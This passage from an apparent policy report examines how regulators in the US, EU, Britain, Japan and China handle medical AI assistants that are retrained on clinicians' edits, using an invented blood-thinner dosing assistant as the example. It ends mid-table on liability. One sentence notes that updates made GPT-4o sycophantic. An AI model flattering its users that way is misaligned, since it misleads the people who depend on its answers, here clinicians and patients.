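A larger λ makes the new model keep more of the old one's correct answers without copying its errors. In the original study, a modest increase in compatibility barely reduced accuracy, but a large increase reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off on average, though the gain varied widely. Neither study tested updates on practising doctors. Personalised models would also give a medical manufacturer more versions to test, and a manufacturer that rents its foundation model may be unable to change how the supplier trains it.

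Compatibility shouldn't always take priority. If an update removes fatal errors that doctors rarely catch, patients are better off with it even if it introduces some unfamiliar errors, provided that doctors hear about them.

Users also need time to learn an assistant's weaknesses. Marvin made about 15 errors before its update, and players found out immediately whenever they accepted one. A doctor who gets ten suggestions each working day, 2% of them wrong, sees about one error a week and may never find out that it was an error. At that rate, seeing 15 errors takes about 15 weeks. A manufacturer that releases a new version every month can't count on doctors to know where the assistant fails, and should assume in its safety case that they don't.

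## US rules: changes approved in advance

A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission to release significant updates to an AI assistant only if the assistant is a medical device. Many assistants for doctors are not, because Congress exempted some decision-support software from device law in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Since 2022, the law has let device makers get permission for a series of planned changes at once.

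### Which assistants are exempt

Software for health professionals is exempt if it meets all four of the law's conditions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
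- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A tool that answers a doctor's question about a drug interaction and shows the guideline passages it used can meet all four. Software that drafts notes from a recorded consultation often stays outside device law because its maker intends it for record-keeping rather than diagnosis or treatment. An alarm that warns of sepsis is probably a device, because it analyses a series of vital signs and calls for urgent action. Tools for patients generally count as devices too, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, since exempt software needs no application.

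The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version on 6 January, sets out the agency's current reading of the conditions. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the guidance without seeking public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, and that it does not specifically mention AI. The FDA's commissioner presented it as a cut in unnecessary regulation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), however, many of the earlier policies remain in place and there is no fundamental deregulation.

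ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* reports that the FDA will now use "enforcement discretion" (choosing not to enforce the device rules) for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change matters for assistants that suggest doses, but it does not exempt the software by law, and a later version of the guidance could reverse it. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* gives the rule of thumb that software is probably outside device regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options rather than commands, and explains itself well enough for a clinician to evaluate its reasoning.

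### How learning can end an exemption

An assistant that meets the conditions at release may stop meeting them as it learns. At first, the enoxaparin assistant shows the patient's weight, the kidney test result and the guideline passage beside each dose. A doctor can redo the calculation, so the maker has a good argument that the product is exempt.

Then the maker starts retraining the model on doctors' edits. For an 80 kg patient, the assistant now suggests 70 mg because doctors have often reduced similar doses, while the passage on the screen still recommends 1 mg per kilogram, or 80 mg. The doctor can see the mismatch but can't review the reason for it, which lies in the retrained weights. The assistant arguably no longer allows independent review, although its label and screen look the same as before.

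Note-drafting software can cross the line in another way. If doctors often add a diagnosis to their drafts, a model trained on these edits may start writing "pneumonia" when the recording mentions only a cough and a fever. The product then suggests diagnoses without showing any basis for them.

The maker could reply that device law depends on intended use, and that it never intended the software to diagnose anyone. This argument is fair for the first few notes that contain a diagnosis nobody spoke aloud, but weak if the maker has seen the pattern and keeps selling the product. A bigger practical problem is that nobody may notice when an exempt product starts to act as a regulated device, because the FDA has no authorised version to compare with the current one and the maker has no duty to report updates to the agency. A careful maker would therefore check each update for this change, for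 example by counting the notes with unspoken diagnoses.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

Under the ordinary rules, once the enoxaparin assistant is cleared as a device, its maker must apply again before making a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Twelve retrainings a year could therefore mean twelve applications. For the highest-risk devices, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, report 53,315 supplementary applications for 1,678 devices by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device.

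The FDA proposed an alternative in a discussion paper in April 2019. A manufacturer would describe its future changes and how it would test them in the original application, and the agency would review this plan together with the product. In its action plan of January 2021, the FDA committed to developing the idea. In December 2022 Congress wrote such plans, called predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), into law in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change consistent with an authorised plan needs no new application.

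*Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4* of the U.S. Code contains two safeguards that bear on learning. First, the device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get a weak first version authorised by promising that it will learn. Second, later products, which are often cleared by comparison with an older device, may be compared only with the version the FDA reviewed, not with versions the manufacturer has since changed under its plan. This limits bio-creep from one product to the next. But if the manufacturer later submits the changed device and the FDA clears it, that version can serve as the comparator.

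The statute covers every kind of device. For AI, the FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found little difference between the draft and the final text apart from a wider title, which covers all AI and not only machine learning. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025, is the current version and recommends the same three-part plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes its flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application. The guidance isn't binding, and PCCPs are optional. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, agency staff stressed that companies may still apply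 separately for each change.

### What a plan contains

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers collecting new data, retraining, testing performance against pass marks fixed in advance, and releasing the update. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which is the best simple protection against bio-creep. If the manufacturer can't resolve an update's failure, it must record the result and not release the update.

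The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others. Updates that are harmless separately may cause harm together, as OpenAI suspected of the changes that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

In an appendix to its 2024 guidance, the FDA lists dozens of questions for manufacturers. It asks, for example, what will trigger retraining, whether there are criteria for a rollback, and how manufacturers will prevent developers from learning too much about test data they plan to reuse. It also asks whether anyone will tell earlier patients if an update would change their results in a way that matters clinically. The FDA leaves the answers to each manufacturer and judges them case by case, so an authorised plan doesn't guarantee any particular standard of testing.

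If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally regard the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to ship between states. The agency could then seek a seizure or an injunction.

### Automatic and local changes

The plan must state whether each change will be manual, meaning that it involves a human decision at some point, or automatic, meaning that the software makes it by itself. The 2024 guidance covers automatic changes, which it also calls "continuous learning". The FDA promises only to "consider" plans that include them, because they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change and discuss the idea with the agency before applying.

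The plan must also separate global changes, which apply to every device, from local changes, which differ between hospitals or patients. For local changes, the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a difference, and its labelling should describe the version each site has. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software recommends ventilator settings, and the manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. A plan can therefore allow several versions of one product, provided that the manufacturer tests each of them.

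### Changes that need a new application

Three kinds of change generally suit a plan: better performance after retraining on new data, new sources of the same kind of input, and some changes in use, such as a claim about a subgroup of the patients for whom the device is already authorised. Changes to the device's intended use do not qualify, and neither do most changes to its indications, meaning the conditions and patients for which the manufacturer recommends it. The FDA illustrates the distinction with hypothetical examples.

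| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care software that detects instability | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
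| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for one group of patients | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung as well |

In the intensive care example, the manufacturer retrains the model to detect instability better and discovers that the model can now predict instability. The manufacturer can't advertise this unplanned improvement without applying again, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

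### A plan for monthly retraining

A plan for an assistant that learns from use might look like this invented outline. The enoxaparin assistant gives each of 200 hospitals 10,000 suggestions a year, and the manufacturer retrains it every month on doctors' edits.

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer commits to |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain the model's weights on edited doses, at most once a month. Staff release one version to all hospitals. |
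| What stays fixed | The drug, the patients, the inputs, the foundation model and the separate program that limits doses |
| Data checks | A pharmacist confirms that each edited dose fits the record and the guideline. No doctor supplies more than 1% of the edits. |
| Retraining | Begins from the originally authorised model, with older cases mixed in, once 2,000 confirmed edits are available |
| Tests | 3,000 new cases chosen at random and 1,000 more patients with kidney failure. Reviewers find no dangerous dose, and the results rule out a rise in wrong doses of more than 1 percentage point over either the original or the latest version. |
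| Release | One week of shadow running, three weeks in five hospitals, then everywhere, with a notice of where errors have become more or less common |
| Rollback | One dangerous dose that gets past the safety checks, or a signal on the chart of weekly errors, restores the whole previous version within an hour |

The impact assessment would explain how these steps address the risks of learning. For example, the test counts underdoses as errors because cautious doctors might teach the assistant to suggest doses that are too low, and the comparison with the original guards against bio-creep.

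Such a plan is expensive, because judging 4,000 cases at five minutes each takes about 330 hours a month. The test will also stop some good updates. If a version makes one dangerous suggestion in 10,000 cases, reviewers have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one in the 4,000 they judge. The FDA would allow a second test only if the cause of the failure lay outside the plan. That might include a damaged data file but not bad luck. Shadow running and the trial in five hospitals take up a whole month, so the manufacturer could hardly release updates faster.

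Local learning would be harder still, because one hospital produces about 830 suggestions a month and would need more than three months to supply 3,000 cases. If each of the 200 hospitals had its own version, the manufacturer could not test every version each month to the same standard on that hospital's patients.

The plan sets out how the manufacturer will check each version, but it can't specify in advance what the assistant will learn from the edits, which errors a future version will make, or whether those errors will occur in places doctors no longer check. The manufacturer can commit to testing doctors on simulated cases, but it can't guarantee how they will perform.

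Outside events can also require changes that the plan doesn't cover. Pharmacists and reviewers judge each dose against the guideline, which may change in July. In the ventilator example, the update fell outside the plan because of a new reference standard. The manufacturer should therefore describe beforehand how it will adopt a revised guideline, although the FDA might not accept a revision that nobody has seen. A new foundation model poses the same problem. If the supplier retires the old model, the manufacturer can run the same tests on the replacement, but it could not have described the replacement when it applied.

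### If the assistant changed after every conversation

An assistant that made 2 million suggestions a year and changed after each one would go through about 5,500 versions a day. Pharmacists could not check each edit before it took effect, and no version would last long enough to be tested on 4,000 cases. Notices to users and comparisons with "the latest version" would become meaningless.

The manufacturer would have to get approval for a range of behaviour instead. Suppose the assistant can learn only three of a doctor's preferences: how to round doses (three options), what time of day to propose (four) and whether to give a short or a long explanation (two). That makes 24 combinations, and the manufacturer can test every one before the first sale. Whatever the assistant learns later, its behaviour will be one of the tested combinations. This fits the FDA's suggestion to set boundaries for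 automatic changes.

A memory that stores free text has no such list of combinations. A doctor may tell it to "start low in frail patients", and the effect depends on how the model interprets "low" and "frail" for each new patient. The manufacturer could let such notes affect only the wording of the explanation, not the dose, but the assistant would then learn little of medical value. The manufacturer might not even need a PCCP for this restricted memory, because PCCPs are for changes that would otherwise require a new application, and manufacturers can make minor changes by documenting them internally.

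### How many devices have a plan

Few devices have used this route, and the counts disagree. Carvalho and colleagues report that 53 devices had PCCPs by the end of 2024. Only 15 of these were among the 1,016 AI devices on the market. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 alone. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

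The two figures can't both be right if they refer to the same kind of device. The count of 28 seems more reliable for 2024, because it appears to rest on the devices' public summaries. Even so, five out of six AI devices authorised that year had no plan. Neither study covers 2025 or 2026, when the statute and the final guidance had been in place for longer, so the share with a plan may have risen since.

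At least one manufacturer has used its PCCP to retrain a model. Fibresolve is software that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients who were not in the training data. The protocol also called for a check that the update was not inferior to the earlier version in subgroups of patients. This is how a PCCP should work, but Fibresolve is a locked device, so it changes only when its maker releases an update and does not learn as clinicians use it.

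Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) describes GE HealthCare's MIM Contour ProtégéAI+ 2.0, which outlines tumours and healthy organs before radiotherapy. The FDA cleared it with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and according to the article, the company can deploy future models "automatically". This appears to mean that GE HealthCare can release them without a new application. Despite the headline, nothing in the article indicates that the software learns from the hospitals that use it.

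There is still no public sign that the FDA has authorised a device that updates itself, although its guidance has allowed for one since December 2024.

### Why plans cover only foreseeable changes

A PCCP arguably excludes much of what makes learning from use attractive. A manufacturer can plan to reduce false alarms, but it can't know in advance that its software will turn out to predict instability, or which faults doctors will report. Each unplanned change may require a new application, and Carvalho and colleagues note that authorisation sometimes takes more than a year.

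Part of the limit comes from Congress. Section 515C refers to "planned changes", so the FDA could hardly approve open-ended learning without a new law. The agency also has its own reason for the limit. It considers most changes to a device's indications "difficult for FDA to assess prospectively", because it would have to judge whether the device will be safe for a use that nobody has yet tested.

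That reason is convincing for new uses. Software that predicts instability may lead staff to treat patients who would never have become unstable, and testing how well it detects instability can't reveal this. The reason is less convincing for repairs. If the enoxaparin assistant mishandles results from a new type of kidney test, patients are safer if the fault is corrected promptly than if it stays in place during a review. The manufacturer can reduce the problem by including broad categories of repair in its plan, with strict tests for each, but the broader the category, the harder it is for the FDA to know what it is approving. Until the FDA authorises a repair, the manufacturer can switch off suggestions for the affected patients.

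Even when a plan covers a change, the FDA checks the method once and the manufacturer applies it. The agency does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan, even when the manufacturer next applies for something else. The manufacturer keeps the test results in its own records, and the public summary of a plan may leave out trade secrets. Yesil Science points out that hospitals must therefore trust the developer's internal validation. A hospital that wants to see the results behind each monthly update should ask for them in its contract.

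## Rules in the European Union, Britain, Japan and China

A manufacturer that wants to retrain its product every month needs to know whether each country where it sells the product requires a fresh assessment of every new version. This section again uses the example of the enoxaparin assistant, which the manufacturer's staff retrain every month on doctors' edits. In the United States, one predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could cover all these updates.

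### Changing a certified device in the EU

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, certify medical devices in all but the lowest class, Class I. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in Class IIa or higher, so the enoxaparin assistant needs a certificate.

Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* explains that the manufacturer of a certified device must inform its notified body of any change that may affect safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether the device needs a complete new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the legal requirements) or only a review of the change, which ends in an addendum to the certificate. Retraining is meant to change performance, so nearly every monthly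 release would have to go to the notified body. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that the paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a fixed model instead.

The MDR also requires software to be repeatable. Hogan Lovells points out that no learning system can comply if this means that the same input must always produce the same output. A more workable reading is that each released version must perform consistently for as long as it is in use. The enoxaparin assistant could meet that standard because each version lasts a month, but an assistant that changed after every conversation could not.

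### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second test for the same change. It treats an AI-based device as high-risk if a notified body must assess it. High-risk devices need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification".

Article 3(23), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider, normally the manufacturer, did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose. An unplanned extension of the enoxaparin assistant to a second blood thinner would clearly qualify.

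The European Commission's *Article 43* states in paragraph 4 that when a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the initial assessment must have covered these changes. The Commission's page for Article 43 still shows the 2024 wording, with a notice that a 2026 law amended the article, so manufacturers should check the exemption against the consolidated text.

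The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The enoxaparin assistant doesn't adapt automatically, because staff retrain and release it. Its monthly updates may be exempt from reassessment anyway, since the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider planned. On this reading, Article 43(4) mainly confirms that automatic changes can also count as planned.

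It is less clear how exact the plan must be. "Retrain every month on doctors' edits" describes a method but not its results. Since the exemption covers predetermined changes to the system *and its performance*, the manufacturer would be wise to state limits, such as a maximum rate of wrong doses overall and in patients with kidney failure. Hogan Lovells expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that leave the device's functions and intended use largely unchanged.

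The larger difficulty is that the MDR has no equivalent of this AI Act exemption. In 2025, two EU advisory groups, one for medical devices and one for AI, issued joint guidance to close the gap. RAPS reported that the groups think changes fixed and assessed in advance should not count as changes to the certified device under the MDR either. But the guidance isn't binding, and OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* stresses that manufacturers must still apply two separate tests, because a substantial modification under one law is not automatically a significant change under the other.

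Notified bodies have reason to be cautious because, as Hogan Lovells notes, rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have increased their liability risk. If a notified body follows the guidance and a planned update later harms someone, it may be accused of failing to review a change that the MDR required it to review. One notified body could therefore accept the enoxaparin plan while another insisted on seeing every version.

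### A legal duty to control feedback loops

Under Article 15(4) of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The wording fits some feedback loops better than others. If the enoxaparin assistant suggests doses that are too low, busy doctors accept them and the manufacturer trains on the accepted doses, a biased output has plainly become an input. The hospital alert that retraining switched off is a harder case, because the model's original estimate was correct and only the treatment it prompted distorted the data. A manufacturer could argue that no output was biased. The word "possibly" weakens that argument, and accepting it would defeat the purpose of the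 rule, but no court or official guidance is known to have settled the point.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers a product that staff retrain by hand. If "continue to learn" means only automatic adaptation, as the recital suggests, the duty would not apply to the enoxaparin manufacturer but would apply to the manufacturer of an otherwise identical product that updates itself. A broader reading makes more sense, because contaminated data do the same damage whether staff or the software starts the retraining.

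The Act leaves the choice of remedy to the developer. It doesn't require a hold-out set, for example, and the duty to minimise the risk is unlikely to oblige a hospital to withhold sepsis alerts from patients to collect cleaner data. For the enoxaparin assistant, reasonable measures would include having a pharmacist check the edits and leaving out doses that doctors accepted unchanged.

Article 15 also requires the instructions for use to declare the product's accuracy. If the product changes monthly, the manufacturer has to revise the figure with each version or declare a minimum that every version will meet. The manufacturer must also take appropriate measures against data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data.

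### When the duties apply

Most of these duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices. In July 2026, the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date.

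| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's definitions, including "substantial modification" |
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's deadline for deciding which AI Act duties to limit where device law already gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in medical devices, including the duty on feedback loops |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including systems already in use |

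The postponement clause does not name the part of the Act that contains Article 43. This probably makes no practical difference, because the rule that classes medical devices as high-risk starts to apply only in August 2028. Until then, the devices do not need the exemption, and the MDR alone governs the enoxaparin assistant's updates.

The AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to products already on sale before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, any such change obliges the provider to comply in full. Nobody has yet said whether retraining on new data changes a product's "design". If it does, the enoxaparin assistant would lose its exemption with its first significant retraining after August 2028, whereas a competitor that never updated its model could keep selling it under the old rules. The competitor's product might well be less safe.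 A manufacturer in this position would do better to prepare for full compliance than to stop improving its product, particularly if it sells to public hospitals, which may count as public authorities and so face the 2030 deadline.

In 2027 the Commission could also limit the Article 15 duty on feedback loops, but only where device law offers equal or better protection. That would be hard to show, because the MDR has no specific rule for devices that continue to learn.

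The same law introduces codes for the kinds of AI that a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers systems "that learn from their environment", so a manufacturer of an adaptive device will need to find a notified body designated for that code. Freyer and colleagues point out that notified bodies are already short of capacity.

### The proposed reform of the device rules

In December 2025, the Commission proposed writing PCCPs into the MDR. For the enoxaparin assistant, the main benefit would be legal certainty. A notified body that accepted the plan would be applying the law instead of relying on guidance that might not protect it in court.

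The reform is still a proposal. As of late August 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee had a draft report with amendments, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still had to agree on a text. Freyer and four colleagues expect adoption in 2027 or 2028. One of the five works for the device maker Philips and another for a law firm, so they have a professional interest in the rules.

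Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans, but as in the United States, these cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee. They say a plan doesn't fit a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new cases, or an assistant that searches a changing database such as PubMed, the index of medical research. Their description of the limit is fair, but they propose no rule of their own for open-ended learning. They ask instead for guidance on the evidence, monitoring and triggers for reassessment when a change falls outside the plan. Such guidance could make unplanned repairs faster without exempting them from review.

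*Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares 76 standards and guidance documents with the MDR's requirements. The challenges it lists include a lack of guidance on how to validate adaptive algorithms continuously. Putting plans into the law would not fill that gap, because the manufacturer and its notified body would still have to work out for themselves how many cases each version must pass and which earlier versions to compare it with.

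Other parts of the reform could remove some assistants from outside review. The Commission wants to make Class I the default for medical software, with higher classes for software that informs or drives care in more serious situations. If an assistant stayed in Class I, its manufacturer would assess its own updates, and the AI Act's high-risk duties would not apply, because they depend on a notified body being involved. Freyer and colleagues doubt that this will happen often. As drafted, the rules can place even software for non-serious situations in Class IIa, and software that fits more than one class is always assigned to the highest.

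Freyer and colleagues are more worried about devices that hospitals make for themselves. These are already exempt from assessment by a notified body under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product is on the market. The reform would let hospitals transfer them to other hospitals for the sake of patients' health, and would give a hospital ten years to stop relying on the exemption once a commercial equivalent appeared. Nearly any medical software can meet the patient-health condition, and small differences in features make it easy to claim that no equivalent exists. A company could supply its assistant as a hospital's "in-house" product, and the assistant could then learn from that hospital's doctors for years without a notified body seeing any of its updates. Freyer and colleagues recommend oversight in proportion to the risk and real control by the hospital, which seems the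 least such a product needs.

### Britain and Japan

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has supported change plans for several years. *Emerging Trends in National Artificial Intelligence Governance for Health* (Leal, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) credits the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada with pioneering them, citing guiding principles that the three agencies published together in October 2023. The principles can help a manufacturer write a good plan, but they don't exempt the planned changes from assessment. The enoxaparin manufacturer should therefore assume that significant updates still need assessment by its approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body, unless it has a firm legal basis for treating them otherwise.

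The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, which Leal and colleagues list among the world's regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, companies and regulators try out a new product, or a new way of assessing it, under controlled conditions. The programme could suit an assistant that learns from use, because a few hospitals could use the monthly versions while the agency checked whether the manufacturer's tests identified the faulty ones. But taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. Freyer and colleagues say the value of the sandboxes proposed for the EU depends on whether policymakers use the results to change the rules for everyone, and the same applies in Britain.

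The MHRA's plans for regulating generative AI are at an early stage. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* describes an October 2026 conference session where British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to such products.

A 2019 amendment to Japanese law created a scheme called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), which took effect in 2020. The manufacturer submits a plan of future improvements, which the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency reviews for the health ministry. Once the ministry has confirmed the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes by notifying the authorities, without a new approval for each one. For the enoxaparin assistant, this resembles the American route, except that the authorities receive a notice of each change. The notices let them know which version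 is in use if reports of harm arrive, but don't prove that an update is safe.

### Why China does not allow learning in use

China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), does not allow a medical device to keep learning while clinicians use it. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) bases its account on the agency's 2022 guideline for AI devices. The algorithm must be locked so that identical inputs give identical results. The NMPA also requires manufacturers to make the whole development process traceable and reproducible, which would be very difficult if the model's parameters changed with every patient. Yu works at a research institute of United Imaging, a Chinese maker of medical scanners.

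A language model that samples its words at random could fail the first requirement even if its weights are frozen. The manufacturer would have to turn off the randomness or prevent it from affecting the dose.

China allows retraining between releases, under rules that differ from those in the United States and the EU. Its regulator, the NMPA, distinguishes changes to the algorithm from changes caused by new training data. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major and needs a new submission, and replacing the foundation model would probably be treated this way. A change caused by new data is major only if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance compared with the last registered version. Otherwise it is minor, and the manufacturer handles it under its own quality management system.

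The monthly enoxaparin update is a change caused by new data, so its classification depends on a test result. In the earlier example, the new version scores 1 percentage point lower than the old one, and exactly one of the two versions is right in 5% of cases.

| Cases in the test | Plausible change in accuracy | Non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin | Classification in China |
|---|---|---|---|
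| 500 | From a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1 | Fails | Minor |
| 3,100 | From a loss of 1.8 points to a loss of 0.2 | Passes | Major |

With 500 cases, the difference isn't statistically significant, so the manufacturer can release the update without a new submission, although the true loss may be as large as 3 points. With 3,100 cases, the difference is significant, and the manufacturer has to apply to the NMPA even though it knows that the loss is below 2 points. On this criterion alone, the company with weaker evidence faces the lighter requirement. A version that is significantly better also counts as a major change.

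As a partial remedy, the NMPA has proposed certified "assessment datasets" that independent laboratories hold and manufacturers never see. If these were large and compulsory, companies could neither avoid review by running small tests nor tune their products to the test cases. Using the datasets is currently voluntary, though Liu and Yu say that it strengthens an application.

One clear advantage of the Chinese rule is that the manufacturer compares each version with the last *registered* one, so bio-creep will eventually show up as a significant difference and trigger a new submission.

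### One assistant under eight sets of rules

According to Leal and colleagues, Canada lets manufacturers use predetermined plans to get changes such as periodic retraining authorised in advance. Singapore introduced a Change Management Program in December 2024, with guidance on handling changes to medical software, including machine-learning software, after it goes on sale. Many other countries have no specific route for adaptive systems. India and Zambia, for example, still regulate medical AI under general device rules.

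The table applies if the enoxaparin assistant counts as a medical device, its intended use stays the same and staff release each monthly version.

| Place | Is monthly retraining allowed? | What the manufacturer files | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, within an authorised plan | The plan, with an application | FDA |
| EU now | Yes, but each version may need review | A notice of each relevant change, unless the notified body accepts a plan | Notified body |
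| EU under the proposed reform | Yes, within an accepted plan | The plan, with the application | Notified body |
| Britain | Yes, subject to the ordinary rules on changes | Significant changes, one at a time | Approved body |
| Japan | Yes, within a confirmed plan | The plan, then a notice of each change | Health ministry, after the agency's review |
| China | Yes, if the device stays locked between releases | A new submission for each major change | The manufacturer classifies the change, and the NMPA reviews major ones |
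| Canada | Yes, within an authorised plan | The plan | Health Canada |
| Singapore | Yes, if it meets the conditions for managed changes | The documents required by the change programme | Health Sciences Authority |

### Do the rules differ in substance?

For this assistant, much of the difference between the regimes in the table is procedural. All of them can allow monthly retraining in some form, and none gives general permission to learn without limits. A manufacturer that fixes the intended use, tests each version against both the original and its predecessor, and keeps good records has done most of the work that any of these regulators would expect. Whether it then sends the results to a ministry or a notified body, or keeps them in its own archive, greatly affects cost and delay but has less effect on what the patient receives.

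China bans devices that learn in use, but this sets it apart less in practice than on paper. US guidance and the EU's AI Act both leave room for devices that update themselves, but there is no public sign that the FDA has authorised one, and the EU's exemption has yet to take practical effect for medical devices.

The American, Japanese and proposed European routes depend on whether the manufacturer planned a change, while the Chinese rule for new data depends on whether the change made a measurable difference. If a retrained version of the assistant makes 3 percentage points fewer errors, the manufacturer can release it at once under an American plan that provides for this improvement, but in China it must apply for approval if the gain is statistically significant. If the manufacturer instead retrains on data from a new group of hospitals that its plan never mentioned, and finds no significant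 difference, it can release the update in China under its own quality system, but in the EU it must tell its notified body if the change may affect safety or performance. China can therefore be more permissive about routine retraining, even though it forbids continuous learning.

Neither criterion is enough alone, because a planned change can still turn out badly, and one with no measurable effect on average accuracy can still harm a small group of patients. The best rule would require both a plan fixed in advance and a test large enough to rule out an unacceptable loss of accuracy, including for the patients at highest risk.

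Who reviews a change can also affect the outcome. The FDA and the NMPA each apply one policy to every manufacturer. The EU has many notified bodies, and as long as the guidance on planned changes isn't binding, the same update could be routine for one company and need a full review for its competitor. The EU's duty to control feedback loops is also a substantive difference, because from 2028 it will bind makers of learning devices whatever their change plans contain.

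These differences create a problem for products sold worldwide. If version 6 is a planned change in the United States, awaits review by a notified body in Germany and counts as a major change in China, hospitals in the three countries will soon be using different versions. Clinicians' edits will reflect the mistakes of the version they use, and the manufacturer will have to keep edits to different versions separate when it trains the next one. It may prefer to retrain monthly internally but release only one or two versions a year, once all the necessary regulators have agreed.

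## Who answers for an error

Regulators decide whether an update may reach patients. If the update then injures someone, courts, insurers and contracts mostly determine who pays. Much of the relevant law dates from a time when products stayed the same after sale.

### An overnight update

In this invented case, a woman with a blood clot weighs 80 kg and has kidney failure. Her hospital's guideline calls for 80 mg of enoxaparin once a day instead of the usual twice, because failing kidneys clear the drug slowly. At midnight the manufacturer sends a new version of the assistant to all 200 hospitals that use it, retrained on edits from 30 other hospitals. Doctors at those 30 hospitals had often changed "once a day" to "twice a day" for patients whose kidneys had recovered since their last test. The edits were right for those patients, but the training data did not show that their kidneys had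 recovered, so the model learned to suggest two injections a day for patients with failing kidneys.

The update passed a test of average accuracy that included few such patients. The separate program that limits doses checks the size of each injection but not the daily total, so it does not block the suggestion. At 4 a.m., eleven hours into a shift, a doctor accepts it without reading the guideline passage beside it. Two days later the woman has a brain bleed that leaves her permanently disabled. By then another update has replaced the faulty version.

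### Cause, blame, explanation and compensation

When people call someone responsible for a harm, they may mean that the person helped to cause it, deserves blame for it, owes an explanation or owes compensation. If a surgeon working alone makes a careless cut, all four are true of the surgeon, but in the enoxaparin case they are not all true of the same party.

| Party | Helped cause the harm? | Deserves blame? | Owes an explanation? | May owe compensation? |
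|---|---|---|---|---|
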